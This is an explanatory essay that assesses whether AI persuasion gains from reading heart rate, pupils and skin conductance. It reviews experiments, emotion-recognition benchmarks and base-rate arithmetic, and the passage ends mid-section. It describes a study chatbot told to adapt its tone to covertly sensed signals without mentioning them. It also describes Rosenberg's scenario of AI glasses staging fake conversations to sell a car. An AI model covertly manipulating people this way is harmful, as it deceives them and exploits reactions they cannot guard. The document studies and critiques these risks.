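# How much more persuasive AI content becomes when it reads and responds to the body

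## The claim that content could persuade better by reading the body

Physiologically adaptive content is text, speech, images or video that a system changes during delivery in response to signals from the recipient's body. Engineers have built such systems since the 1990s, mostly to keep pilots alert or games at the right difficulty. Some researchers and campaigners now warn that AI could apply the technique to persuasion, and that a persuader able to read the body would have unusual power to manipulate people.

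In *Sensed but Not Told*, an experiment at Adelaide University, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue against opinions held by 24 volunteers wearing virtual-reality headsets. A sensor in the visor measured each person's heart rate, and cameras tracked the width of their pupils. After every spoken reply, the software calculated how much those readings had varied during the turn and sent the figures to the language model behind the chatbot, together with the person's resting averages. The model had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone to suit it, and never mention the signals. It answered in two sentences at most. During the first two of their four conversations, the volunteers did not know about the measurements or how the chatbot used them. They rated the chatbot more persuasive when it had the readings.

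Engineers call such a cycle a closed loop: the system senses a response, changes its output, senses the new response and adjusts again.

### What sets it apart from its neighbours

Personalisation fits a message to stable facts about a person, such as age, politics or personality. Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Personalizing persuasive technologies*, described one form of it, the persuasion profile, which records the kinds of appeal a person tends to go along with. A system can build this profile from questionnaires or past behaviour before the conversation starts. Body signals arrive during the conversation. According to Wei and colleagues, physiological adaptation can respond to changes within a person, while a profile captures only differences between people. Two people with identical profiles might get different messages because one has a racing heart.

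Advertisers have also measured bodies for a long time, but only before a commercial is broadcast. In neuromarketing, a company shows several versions of a commercial to a small panel, records the panel's brain activity or sweating, and picks one version to broadcast to everyone.

An ordinary chatbot is the hardest system to distinguish from one that reads the body, because it already runs a closed loop in which each message depends on what the person has typed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people in which language models held political conversations averaging seven turns and nine minutes, without sensors. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word message written by the same model. Some of that gain probably comes from the greater number of facts that fit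 into a conversation. Still, a text chatbot already gets part of the benefit of reacting to its listener, so body signals can only add some or all of the rest.

### The signals and what they measure

Pulse is the easiest signal to obtain. When the sympathetic nervous system, the "fight or flight" branch, becomes more active, heart rate rises and the time between beats varies less. The "rest and digest" branch has the opposite effect. Skin conductance, how easily the skin carries a small current, rises with sweating, which only the sympathetic branch controls. Pupils widen with excitement and mental effort, but also in dim light. Electroencephalography (EEG), the usual measure of brain activity, records faint voltages through electrodes on the scalp.

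Psychologists commonly describe feelings along two dimensions, arousal and valence, a scheme that goes back to James Russell. Arousal is how activated or calm a person is, and valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. Anger and delight are both high in arousal but sit at opposite ends of valence. *Analysis and Use of the Emotional Context with Wearable Devices for Games* used this scheme to infer how players felt.

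Pulse and sweat mostly follow arousal. A faster heart can accompany fear, joy or hard thinking, and a persuader would want to know which. *Psychophysiological Measures of Reactance to Persuasive Messages Advocating Limited Meat Consumption* (2019) is a small test of this problem. The researchers, at Philips and Eindhoven University of Technology, hoped that a system could one day detect from the body that a message was provoking resistance and switch to another. They showed regular meat-eaters a three-minute appeal to eat less meat, in pushy language for one group and gentle language for the other. Heart rate rose by an average of 1.3 beats a minute during the appeals. In a questionnaire, people who got the pushy version reported more anger, but the wording made no significant difference to any of the bodily measures.

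### How researchers measure persuasion

The usual measure of persuasion is attitude change. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with a political statement, had them talk with a chatbot, and asked again. They then compared the average final answer with that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation, because answers drift a little when people give them twice. One point is one unit on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100, so if the treated group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the conversation shifted attitudes by eight points.

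Many laboratory studies use a scale from 1 to 7, which has six steps, so one step is about 17 points on a 100-point scale. The conversion is rough because a person who has moved by five points cannot report it on the 1-to-7 scale, so the average depends on a few people who move a whole step.

Ratings of how persuasive a message seemed can differ from how much it changed attitudes. One of the Adelaide volunteers told Wei and colleagues that the chatbot's points were quite valid but had not changed his or her mind.

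Behaviour is a stricter test of persuasion than attitudes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured attitudes on the 0 to 100 scale and, in a further study, counted the money people gave to Save the Children after talking with an AI or a professional canvasser. Attitudes and behaviour need not change together. In charity experiments that Wei and colleagues review, changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality altered people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change how much they donated.

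### From sensing emotion to the "manipulation problem"

The idea of a persuader that senses emotion is about twenty years old. In *Communication and Persuasion Technology*, van den Broek, Schut and colleagues (2006), a group linked to the University of Twente, presented a four-page framework at the first international conference on persuasive technology, held in Eindhoven in May 2006. The framework used variability in heart rate and voice pitch as inputs because neither would disturb the user. The group reported two experiments to validate the measures, but left persuasion to future systems that would sense people's emotions and "adopt suitable persuasion strategies".

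Meanwhile, other engineers were building systems that respond to the body for different purposes. Loewe and Nadj (2020), in *Physio-Adaptive Systems*, reviewed 44 working prototypes from 1994 to 2019 that share a structure called the biocybernetic loop. The system collects bodily data, uses them to decide what state the user is in, and then adapts. To make that decision, it can use a simple rule, such as a heart-rate threshold, or a machine-learning model. One system for drivers told a joke when it detected boredom and gave calming advice when it detected panic. In 61% of the studies, the system adjusted how hard a task was. *Evaluation of an Adaptive Game that Uses EEG Measures* describes a version of Tetris that changes with the player's brain activity. Loewe and Nadj list health, gaming, aviation, traffic and learning as applications, but not persuasion.

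The two lines of work came together in *Physiology-based personalization of persuasive technology* (2022), a review by Spelt, Westerink and colleagues. Joyce Westerink had also helped develop the 2006 framework. The review puts a biocybernetic loop at the centre of persuasive technology and separates two ways of using it. State-based adaptation responds to the person's current condition, such as stress, so a system might wait for a better moment or soften its tone. Reactivity-based adaptation responds to how strongly the body reacts to something, such as a particular message, so a system might try an argument and drop it if the reaction is unfavourable. The aim was to better support people who want to change a habit, but the review also discusses ethics because of the potential impact of such systems.

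Louis Rosenberg, of the company Unanimous AI, warned about the same loop. He had worked on augmented reality in the early 1990s and filed a patent application on conversational advertising in 2005. In *The Manipulation Problem*, Rosenberg (2023) described the persuader as a control system, which steers something towards a target by measuring it and correcting. His example is a thermostat, which uses a thermometer's readings to turn the heat up or down until the house reaches the set temperature. In Rosenberg's version, the person replaces the house and a sponsor's goal replaces the set temperature. The AI agent tries to influence the person, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics to increase the effect, and repeats.

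He grants that people normally call this a conversation and that human salespeople do it every day, but he argues that machines will be better at it. AI can detect facial movements too slight for a human observer to see, faint changes in facial colour as blood flow shifts, and small changes in the pupils. It can also record what worked on each person and improve from one conversation to the next. He compares influence campaigns on social media to buckshot, and conversational agents to "heat seeking missiles".

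By January 2026, the list of sensors had grown to include heart-rate monitors, skin sensors and EEG. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) imagines a man in a coffeehouse who is shopping for a car and wearing AI glasses. While he looks away, the glasses display a virtual couple at the next table, realistic enough to pass for customers. The couple make small talk until his gaze or pupils indicate that he is listening, and then one of them mentions their new car. Without him saying a word, they talk more about the engine if his attention sharpens when it comes up, and drop the sound system if that makes his attention fade. Rosenberg expects that this kind of loop could become "the most effective form of targeted manipulation ever developed", and wants regulators to ban real-time feedback loops in which AI agents optimise their persuasive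 effect on a person.

The coffeehouse example illustrates something body signals might do that words cannot, which is let a system adapt to someone who is not talking to it. But the comparison with a thermostat is imperfect, because a thermostat measures the same thing it controls. The coffeehouse system measures pupils in order to sell a car, and it has to guess how the two are related because no sensor shows whether the man has moved closer to buying. Designers of games and cockpits mostly avoid this problem because the state they measure is the one they want to control. If a pilot is overloaded, the system takes over some of the work, and the next reading shows whether the overload has gone.

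Rosenberg's evidence also covers only parts of the loop. He cites studies in which AI detected faint expressions, and a game-playing system that learned to bluff. In *Conversational Agents*, a shorter account for the XR Guild, he cites an experiment in which people who debated GPT-4 had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. GPT-4 had text and some basic information about its opponent, but no bodily data. The experiment is evidence that AI persuades well, but it did not test whether sensors would make it persuade better.

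The Emotional AI Lab's *AI Propaganda Isn't Just a Content Problem. It's an Emotional Infrastructure Problem* raises similar fears. It describes a progression from social media feeds that learn what provokes each user, to systems that infer feelings from faces, voices and physiology, to devices that read the brain. It draws on a chapter by Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay, who set two scenarios in a fictional country with lax data protection. Beyond changes in opinion, they fear the erosion of people's basic sense of self and of trust in the world, which an attitude scale would mostly miss.

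All of these accounts involve secrecy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) separates persuasion, which can work through reasons a person consciously weighs, from manipulation, which often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to get past scrutiny. Adaptive systems can be hidden to different degrees. *Physiologically Driven Storytelling* (2020), which presents a tool for stories that change with the reader's physiology, distinguishes biofeedback, where users know that the system measures them and responds, from systems whose users know about the measuring but do not notice the response. The man in the coffeehouse knows about neither the measuring nor the response. Secrecy affects how wrong the practice is, and perhaps how well it works, but a hidden system that adds no persuasion would be more a violation of privacy than a new way to influence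 belief.

### The warning and its premises

The strongest warning the sources support starts from the claim that AI already out-argues skilled humans using words alone. People can guard their words but have little control over their pulse or pupils, so a system that reads these gets an honest reaction to every sentence, even from people who stay silent or pretend to agree. It can detect that an argument is failing before the listener objects, switch to another, and record what worked. A human persuader can do a little of this with one person at a time, but a company could do it with everyone who wears its device, and they would have no way of noticing. If each step holds, this form of influence would have no real precedent, and a ban would be a modest response.

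The argument needs five things to be true.

1. Sensors can read the relevant state. A reading of general activation may be too vague, since a persuader needs to know something it can act on, such as whether the listener is angry or interested. Wei and colleagues themselves treat heart rate and pupil size as ambiguous clues and not as measurements of emotion.

2. The state changes which message works, or when a message works. This is the premise that the warnings discuss least. If the same argument is the best one for calm people and for agitated people, then perfect knowledge of who is calm is worth nothing.

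3. The system can produce the better message in time. Language models have made the writing fast, and that is the main thing that has changed since 2006. Choosing what to write is another matter. The Tetris researchers found that linking a player's state to the right response took careful design, down to how often the game should react at all, and an argument offers many more possible moves than Tetris.

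4. The signal adds to what words and behaviour already reveal. Someone who types "that's ridiculous" has disclosed a good deal without a heart monitor. There is also a warning from personalisation here. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave language models information about the person they were talking to, including their starting attitude and their reasons for it, the gain averaged 0.43 points and never passed one point under any method. A momentary state may be more useful than a profile, but information about a person does not turn into persuasion by itself.

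5. Enough people can be reached. Someone has to be wearing the sensor, and the persuader has to get the data while the conversation is still going on.

If any of the first four fails, the persuader would gain little or nothing from the sensors. Reach affects how much harm the technique could do in total, but not how much better it works on one person.

### The added advantage

The relevant measure is the added advantage, meaning how much more a system persuades with body signals than the same system does without them. A chatbot that reads the body might move people by ten points, but if it would move them just as far without body signals, the signals add nothing. The advantage is most naturally measured in points of attitude change, or in extra money or votes where researchers measure behaviour.

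It is hard to compare the same system with and without body signals, because telling a model to watch for emotion and adapt its tone may change how it writes even if the readings are worthless. A clean comparison therefore needs a sham-signal control, in which the system gets the same instructions to adapt but the signals are random or come from someone else.

A made-up example shows how the premises combine. Suppose listeners are calm half the time and agitated the other half, and a system has two messages. Message A moves calm people by 10 points and agitated people by 6. Message B moves them by 7 and 8. A system that cannot tell the two states apart should always send A, which averages 8 points. A system that reads the state perfectly sends A to calm people and B to agitated people, and averages 9. Reading the state adds only one point because A is not much worse than B for agitated people.

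Real sensors make mistakes. If the system reads each state correctly 70% of the time, its average drops to 8.25, and it loses three quarters of its advantage. At 60% the average is 8, no better than ignoring the body and sending A to everyone. At 50%, which is guessing, the system does worse than that.

Now suppose the system can already judge the listener's state correctly 70% of the time from their words, and a heart-rate sensor raises this to 80%. The average rises only from 8.25 to 8.5, even though the system has become distinctly better at reading people.

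## How accurately wearables identify emotional state

The example above assumed that the system could judge a listener's state with 70% or 80% accuracy. In a real wearable, a sensor measures something physical, such as the time between heartbeats, and software then infers a state from the measurement. The sensors are fairly accurate while the wearer sits still, and most of the difficulty lies in the inference. *The Use of Digitally Assessed Stress Levels to Model Change Processes*, which follows seven psychotherapy cases with a Garmin fitness tracker, cites two comparisons in which consumer devices measured resting heart rate accurately.

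### Why a fast pulse can mean many things

The autonomic nervous system controls the heart, sweat glands and pupils, along with digestion, breathing and body temperature, and most of its work has nothing to do with emotion. Exercise, caffeine, a hot room, standing up and laughter all raise the pulse. Eiko Fried, a psychologist at Leiden University, told *The Guardian* that heart rate also goes up with sexual arousal and joyful experiences, according to Gizmodo's *New study finds smartwatches aren't that good at measuring stress*.

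Another problem is that the strength of the skin conductance signal depends on the wearer's skin and on how well the sensor touches it (Chai, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *Artifact Annotations Partially Substitute for Per-User Calibration*). A level that indicates excitement in one wearer may be normal for another.

Some of these causes are easy to rule out. Most smartwatches contain a motion sensor, which can detect that the wearer has just climbed the stairs. But wrist sensors can't detect that the wearer drank coffee, or distinguish worry about an argument from worry about the rent. A persuasive system also has a record of what it said and when, which a watch alone lacks. If the wearer's pulse jumps three seconds after a sentence about immigration, the sentence is a likely cause. But the jump could reflect anger or enthusiasm, and the system would need to respond to them in opposite ways.

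Psychologists have long disputed whether bodily signals can, even in principle, distinguish anger from enthusiasm. In 2010 Sylvia Kreibig reviewed 134 studies of how emotions affect the autonomic nervous system. The review covered 16 emotions and collected the bodily responses observed for each, according to *Toward Emotion Recognition From Physiological Signals in the Wild* (Larradet, Niewiadomski and colleagues, 2020). Kreibig concluded that emotions have fairly specific patterns, provided they are split into subtypes. For example, sadness with crying tends to activate the body, while sadness without crying tends to slow it down.

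Erika Siegel, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a 2018 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled the results of 202 laboratory studies. Emotions changed many of the bodily measures compared with rest, but the pattern of changes did not clearly separate one emotion from another, and the response to the same emotion varied a lot between studies. They took this as support for the theory of constructed emotion, in which "anger" names a varied set of episodes that need not share a pattern of bodily changes.

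The two camps partly agree. Kreibig's side accepts that the body's pattern of response depends on the kind of anger and the situation that produced it. Siegel's side accepts that emotion affects the body and that the variation within an emotion is meaningful, not just noise. They still disagree about whether anger has a signature that holds across people and situations. A general-purpose emotion detector needs such a signature. A system that only has to interpret one person in one conversation might manage without it, but it would need data to learn that person's reactions.

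### How quickly each signal reacts

A persuader who wants to adjust its next reply needs a reading before the reply is due. The body signals differ greatly here.

| Signal | Typical speed | Use within a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity (EEG) | A fraction of a second | Fast enough, but a single response is hard to pick out of the background noise |
| Pupil size | Starts to change within about half a second and peaks after one or two | Fast enough if the lighting is steady |
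| Heart rate | A few seconds | Fast enough for a turn |
| Skin conductance response | Starts after one to three seconds, then rises for one to three more | Fast enough for a turn, too slow for single sentences |
| Heart rate variability | Usually needs a minute or more of heartbeats, and five minutes by convention | Too slow for most turns |
| Garmin stress score | A new value every three minutes | Too slow |

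The rise time for skin conductance comes from a survey by Liu and Ning (2026), *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection*, which also reports that the signal takes another two to ten seconds to fall halfway back. A spoken sentence lasts only a few seconds, so the responses to neighbouring sentences overlap. Skin conductance also has a baseline that drifts over tens of seconds or minutes and is little help in judging the response to the latest remark.

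In the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, a turn took about 77 seconds on average, and a Garmin device would produce only three stress scores in a whole conversation. Software that infers emotion from skin conductance also often works on longer stretches than a persuader would like. Chai and colleagues gave their model 60 seconds of signal at a time, which would cover most of a turn, including the AI's argument, the person's reading of it, and some of the reply. From that, the model might detect that the turn as a whole was exciting, but not which claim caused the excitement. Computing power is no obstacle, since their model processed each window in about ten milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

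### How the test design sets the score

Papers on emotion recognition often report accuracies above 90%, but these figures depend heavily on whose data the models were trained on, so they don't mean the problem is solved.

For *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Collected with a Wrist Device* (2023), Mattern, Jackson and colleagues asked 45 people to recall and write about personal experiences of sadness, excitement, fear and relaxation. Participants wore an Empatica wristband, a research device that measures pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement. Cleaning the data left 134 usable recordings from 40 people. Random guessing among the four emotions would be right 25% of the time.

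They then cut each recording into several segments and tested the same kind of model in two ways. In one test, they shuffled all the segments, trained the model on nine tenths of them, and got 75% accuracy on the rest. In the other, they trained the model on everyone except one person, tested it on that person, and repeated this for each person. Accuracy was 32%. This second test, called subject-independent or leave-one-subject-out, measures how the detector would do on a new customer.

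The 75% may overstate a detector's accuracy even for a person whose data it was trained on. With shuffled segments, the model can train on one minute of someone's fear recording and be tested on the next. Skin temperature, posture and the fit of the wristband barely change in between, so the model can succeed by recognising the recording rather than the fear. A fairer test would use recordings of the same person's fear from different days for training and testing. When Mattern and colleagues took only one segment from each recording, shuffling no longer helped much, and accuracy fell to 36%.

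The same weakness probably explains some of the most impressive results. *An ensemble deep learning framework for emotion recognition through wearable devices* (Nandini, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) reports 99% accuracy in distinguishing nine emotions with a Samsung watch. The data came from 43 people watching short film clips, each meant to produce one emotion. The paper describes dividing the data into training and test sets by share of the data, not by person, so parts of one person's two-minute fear recording could appear in both sets. The system was only 73% accurate at telling high arousal from low, which suggests a problem because that ought to be easier than distinguishing nine emotions.

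### The pooled figure of 86%

*The Performance of Wearable AI in Detecting Stress Among Students* (Abd-alrazaq, Alajlani and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 19 studies and pooled results from the six that reported enough detail, finding an average accuracy of 85.6%. Individual estimates across all the studies varied widely, from 48% to 100%, and the confidence interval for the pooled average was 70% to 93%.

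The average is also biased upwards because most of the studies tried several combinations of data and settings, and the reviewers took the best result for each algorithm. Suppose a laboratory tests ten versions of a detector, each truly right 75% of the time, and chance scatters the measured scores with a standard deviation of five points. If the scores were independent, the best of the ten would average about 83%. Scores from versions tested on the same people are not independent, so the real bias is smaller, but it is always upwards. Only two of the 19 studies used leave-one-out testing.

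In the review, pooled accuracy was 93% in studies that defined stress by the experiment, counting anyone doing mental arithmetic as stressed and anyone resting as calm. It was 71% in studies that asked students how stressed they felt. The reviewers suggest that labels from the experiment are more reliable. The higher accuracy may instead reflect an easier task, because people doing arithmetic in a laboratory differ from resting people in many ways besides stress. The two groups of studies also differed in sensors and sample size, so the gap may have several causes. The 71% figure is more relevant to persuasion because a persuader would care about how the listener feels.

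Abd-alrazaq, AlSaad and colleagues (2023), in *Wearable Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Anxiety*, also pooled the highest results from each of 17 studies and found an accuracy of 82%.

### Nineteen datasets under one protocol

*FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built to compare methods on equal terms, is a much better guide. It tested 16 types of model on 19 public datasets of between 11 and 88 people each, using the two signals that wristbands most often record, skin conductance and the optically measured pulse. Some datasets were recorded in laboratories, where people watched films, gave speeches or did memory tasks, a few in semi-realistic settings such as mock job interviews, and four entirely in daily life. The models had to classify arousal as high or low and valence as pleasant or unpleasant, always for people whose data had not been used in training.

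Singh and colleagues mostly report a measure called F1, which combines two others. If a detector raises a flag whenever it finds high arousal, its precision is the share of flags that are right, and its recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of high-arousal moments that it flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. Whether a score is good depends on how common the state is. For example, a program that ignores the sensors and always answers "high" catches every high-arousal moment, so its recall is 1, and its precision equals the share of moments that really are high. If that share is 50%, its F1 is 0.67. If the share is 75%, its F1 is 0.86, so a detector that scores 0.80 on the same data does worse than a program that ignores the sensors.

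The benchmark appears to report plain F1, which scores only one class, rather than the version that averages over both classes and penalizes always guessing the same label. The evidence comes from a dataset in which people did easy and hard memory tasks. Singh and colleagues labelled the easy task low in arousal and pleasant, and the hard one high in arousal and unpleasant. Classifying arousal and classifying valence are therefore the same problem in this dataset, yet the best scores are 0.83 for arousal and 0.59 for valence. An F1 averaged over both classes would barely differ between the two. Plain F1 differs a lot because two thirds of the samples have one label and one third have the other.

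Singh and colleagues also publish the number of samples of each class in a dataset, so the trivial guesser's score can be calculated. The table gives that score for arousal in eight of the datasets. Each "best" score is the highest any model reached with any combination of the two signals.

| Dataset | What people did | Share of samples with high arousal | Best F1 | F1 from always answering "high" |
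|---|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | Laboratory: funny clips, public-speaking stress, meditation | 50% | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| CASE | Laboratory: videos | 25% | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| EmoWear | Laboratory: 38 video clips | 55% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| ForDigitStress | Semi-realistic: online job interviews | 86% | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| NURSE | Daily life: hospital shifts | 45% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| LAUREATE | Daily life: university classes | 74% | 0.82 | 0.85 |
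| DAPPER | Daily life: five ordinary days | 75% | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| ADARP | Daily life: people with alcohol use disorder | 76% | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The best model beat the trivial guesser by more than 0.05 in only four of the 19 datasets and scored lower in nine. In one of the four, people were lifting chairs, running and jumping, so the sensors were mostly detecting exercise. Two of the other three involved the stress of speaking in front of a panel or being interviewed for a job. The comparison slightly favors the guesser because many of the models' scores are averages over individual people, but picking the best of so many models after seeing the results favors the models.

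A detector that scores lower than the guesser may still be useful. F1 penalizes false alarms only lightly when most moments are high in arousal, so a detector that distinguishes high from low arousal can score lower than a guesser that doesn't. But when a guesser does better, an F1 of 0.8 from daily life is no evidence that the sensors work.

For arousal, the models did slightly better than the trivial guesser in the laboratory and slightly worse in daily life. Their best F1 scores averaged 0.66 on the laboratory datasets, where the guesser averaged 0.64, and 0.77 on the daily-life datasets, where it averaged 0.80. The higher raw scores in daily life therefore don't show that arousal is easier to identify there.

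The daily-life datasets have another limitation for studying persuasion. People reported their feelings only a few times a day, so each label covers a long stretch of signal. For DAPPER and ADARP, Singh and colleagues used the signal from two hours before each report to fifteen minutes after it. Even a perfect score on such data would show only that a wristband can detect how someone generally felt over a couple of hours, not how they reacted to a sentence.

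Models score almost as well on valence as on arousal, even though pulse and sweat mostly follow arousal, which should make valence harder to identify. With skin conductance, the average best F1 was 0.68 for arousal and 0.66 for valence. Part of the reason is that in several datasets, as in the memory tasks, researchers inferred both labels from the same task, so a model that detects effort gets credit for detecting displeasure. Imbalanced data account for more of it. The best valence F1 in daily life is 0.94 on DAPPER, but about 90% of the samples there share one valence label, so a program that always gave that label would score 0.95.

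A persuader would need to read both dimensions at once to tell an angry listener from a delighted one. The benchmark includes this harder test, with four classes: activated and pleasant, activated and unpleasant, calm and pleasant, and calm and unpleasant. Thirteen datasets contain samples of all four, and the median of their best scores is 0.55. Random guessing among four equally common classes would score 0.25. WESAD, which put people in strong and very different situations, reaches 0.99. In the four datasets that used only video clips on an ordinary screen, the best scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.72, and the best score for clips in virtual reality was 0.31. Singh and colleagues suspect that the clips in the lowest-scoring datasets were too mild to produce clear bodily responses. But researchers had chosen those clips to stir emotion, and most political arguments are milder still.

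Singh and colleagues are more hopeful about carrying a model from one setting to another. They found that models trained on daily-life data reached an F1 of up to 0.79 on laboratory data. But when they trained on some daily-life datasets and tested on another, the best scores were 0.49 for arousal and 0.42 for valence. The same test with laboratory datasets gave 0.52 and 0.54. It would be odd for a model to perform better in a new setting than in its own, and the difference probably arose because the tests within a setting used only two of the model types.

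### Larger models and bigger data

All of these datasets are small by the standards of modern AI. Language models improved greatly once developers trained them on huge amounts of unlabelled text, and wearables produce plenty of unlabelled signal. A model pretrained on that signal might learn the structure of bodily signals and then need only a few labelled examples of emotion.

In *A Foundation Model for Electrodermal Activity Data*, Alchieri, Alecci and colleagues (2026) combined 29 public datasets of skin conductance, with about 23,000 hours of recordings from 731 people, and pretrained a model called UME on most of the data. UME did better than models using generic statistical summaries of the signal, and about as well as models using features that specialists had designed by hand for skin conductance. Balanced accuracy rarely exceeded 0.7 across the tasks, which included stress, sleep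 and engagement.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share a detector gets right in each class. It is less misleading than F1 because a trivial guesser always scores 0.5 when there are two classes. A score of 0.7 is therefore modestly better than guessing. In the earlier two-message example, the system lost most of its advantage at that level of accuracy.

Singh and colleagues also included pretrained models, which had learned to match signals with people's written descriptions of their feelings. These models scored best in 71 of 114 comparisons, and simple methods that predate deep learning scored best in many of the rest. Liu and Ning tested stress detectors in five datasets, on people whose data had not been used in training. They found that simple models using hand-designed features outperformed neural networks that worked directly on the raw signal.

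Results from academic data may not carry over to companies' models, which can be trained on far more data. Alchieri and colleagues list a model that Narayanswamy and colleagues at Google trained in 2024 on about 40 million hours of data from 165,000 people, well over a thousand times what Alchieri and colleagues had. UME improved as its training data grew, and nobody outside the companies knows how well the largest private models identify emotion. More data can help with noise, movement and differences between people. But if joy and fear produce much the same pulse in a given situation, no amount of pulse data will separate them. Labelled examples of emotion also remain scarce, even for a company with millions of watches, because someone has to ask people how they feel.

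### Calibrating to one person

Because people differ so much, a detector should do better once it has adjusted to its wearer. The simplest adjustment is to measure how high the person's signal usually is and how much it varies, then express each new reading relative to both. The chatbot at Adelaide University received resting averages for this reason.

Chai and colleagues noticed that researchers often make this adjustment without saying so. Of the 50 published studies they read that used the WESAD dataset, only five stated where the figures for the adjustment came from. Many tests that count as subject-independent keep a person's labels out of training but may still use that person's whole recording to set the scale. A device that someone has just put on has no such recording. The whole recording also includes data from after the moment the model is classifying.

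Chai and colleagues pretrained a small network to spot distortions in skin-conductance signals, which experts had marked by hand. They then tested how well it and an identical network trained from scratch could tell stress, amusement and a neutral state apart in people neither had been trained on. When the signals were scaled using only other people's data, as they would be on first use, pretraining raised the F1 score (averaged over the classes) by 0.08 to 0.23. When they were scaled using the wearer's own full recording, the gain shrank to 0.02 to 0.05 and was no longer statistically significant. So a little calibration could supply a good part of what pretraining had. In a second dataset of 26 people, calibration instead made pretraining more useful, so this is not yet a general rule.

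The benchmark of 19 datasets scaled the hand-designed features to each participant's own range. Its scores for people outside the training data therefore depend on information about how much each person's signal varies, and a detector would probably be less accurate for a new wearer without it.

Adjusting the scale also doesn't solve the harder problem. It can show that a reading is high for this person, but not whether their pulse rises with anger, interest or both. To learn that, a system needs labeled examples of the person's emotions. A conversational AI could collect some, because people say things like "that annoys me" while the sensor is running. Over many conversations, this might produce a detector far better than any in the published tests. But it would learn from moments when the person had already expressed the feeling in words, so its value would depend on whether it also worked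 when they said nothing. I know of no published test of this.

### Stress scores on consumer watches

Millions of people already wear a device that is supposed to read their state. Garmin's software calculates a stress score from 0 to 100 using heart rate and its variability. *Assessing the psychobiological demands of high-fidelity training in pre-hospital emergency medicine* explains that a score above 25 indicates that the "fight or flight" branch of the nervous system dominates, and that the calculation accounts for movement.

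The largest test of whether this number matches how people feel is a Dutch study, *Associations between ecological momentary assessment and passive sensor data* (Siepe, Tutunji et al., 2025), in which 781 students wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for three months. A phone app asked them about their current state four times a day, mostly on scales from 1 to 7 (Siepe, 2025, talk). The researchers were building an early-warning system for depression and hoped that watch data could replace some of the questions.

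For most students, the watch's stress measure had "very weak to no associations" with their own reports, according to the paper as quoted in The Star's *Smartwatches may be getting your stress levels wrong, study finds* (2025). Fried called the correlation "basically zero". Each student gave hundreds of reports, so a strong link would have had plenty of chance to appear.

Smaller studies suggest that Garmin's stress score reflects something other than distress. *Are you stressed or just excited?*, by Van der Mee and colleagues, compared the score with moods that people reported five times a day over 28 days. According to *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of stress measurement in students, the study found that the score was associated with positive moods of high and moderate intensity, but not with highly activated negative moods. A persuader relying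 on the score might therefore mistake a cheerful listener for a stressed one. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025), heart rate had the strongest association with the stress people reported, and the Garmin score added only marginal predictive value.

A mismatch between a watch's reading and a person's self-report doesn't by itself show that the watch is right. The watch could be right, since self-reports are imperfect too, and someone may be tense without noticing or admitting it. Warnings about manipulation rest on this possibility that the body may hold information the person would not give. But if the watch is right and the person wrong, something else should confirm it, such as a change in what the person does next.

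The results also conflict less with the pooled figure of 86% than they seem to. A person who must do sums aloud for a stern panel has a strong reaction at a known time, which sensors can detect. In daily life, sensors mostly cannot tell apart mild stress, mild pleasure, and the effects of coffee and climbing stairs. A conversation with a chatbot is more like daily life than the panel test, although a heated argument may be somewhat closer to the test.

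### When the state is rare

Suppose a detector detects 80% of stressful moments and correctly raises no alert in 80% of calm ones (its specificity). These figures are generous, since Abd-alrazaq and colleagues found averages of about 75% on both measures for detecting stress in students, based on six studies for the first and two for the second.

Suppose a detector correctly identifies 80% of stressful moments and 80% of calm ones, so most people would describe it as 80% accurate. Suppose also that 10% of the wearer's moments are stressful. Out of 1,000 moments, the detector flags 80 of the 100 stressful ones and 180 of the 900 calm ones. Only 80 of those 260 alarms, or about 31%, are correct.

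Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when most moments are calm. If people were stressed half the time, 80% of the alarms would be right. If they were stressed 10% of the time, the detector would need a specificity of about 91% for even half of its alarms to be right.

An alarm still raises the chance that the person is stressed from 10% to 31%, and silence lowers it to under 3%. This is useful only if it changes which message the system should send. In the earlier example, message A gains 10 points with calm people and 6 with agitated people, while message B gains 7 and 8. If only 10% of listeners are agitated, sending A to everyone gains 9.6 points on average. Switching to B at every alarm gains 9.2, because most of the people who receive B are calm. Even after an alarm, A gains more than B on average (8.8 points to 7.3), so a system that accounted for the base rate would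 send A to everyone, and the sensor would add nothing.

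## Whether a person's state changes which message works

Warnings about persuaders that read the body often combine three claims: people's bodies react while someone tries to persuade them, these reactions predict who will change their mind, and fitting the message to a person's state persuades them more. Even with good sensors, adapting the message helps a persuader only if the third claim is true, and researchers have tested that claim the least.

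### Bodies react most in people who disagree

Hanne Spelt, of Philips and Eindhoven University of Technology, ran several of the most relevant experiments. In *Exploring physiologic reactions to persuasive information*, Spelt, Asta and colleagues (2022) showed 70 people who ate medium or large amounts of meat a video in favour of eating less. The video strengthened their moral beliefs about eating meat, their sense of control over what they ate and their intention to cut down. Their arousal, measured by skin conductance and heart activity, rose during the video, and it rose more in people whose motives were further from the video's aim.

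A strong reaction was therefore partly a sign that the person had disagreed from the start. Knowing that someone disagrees is useful, but a chatbot can find out by asking.

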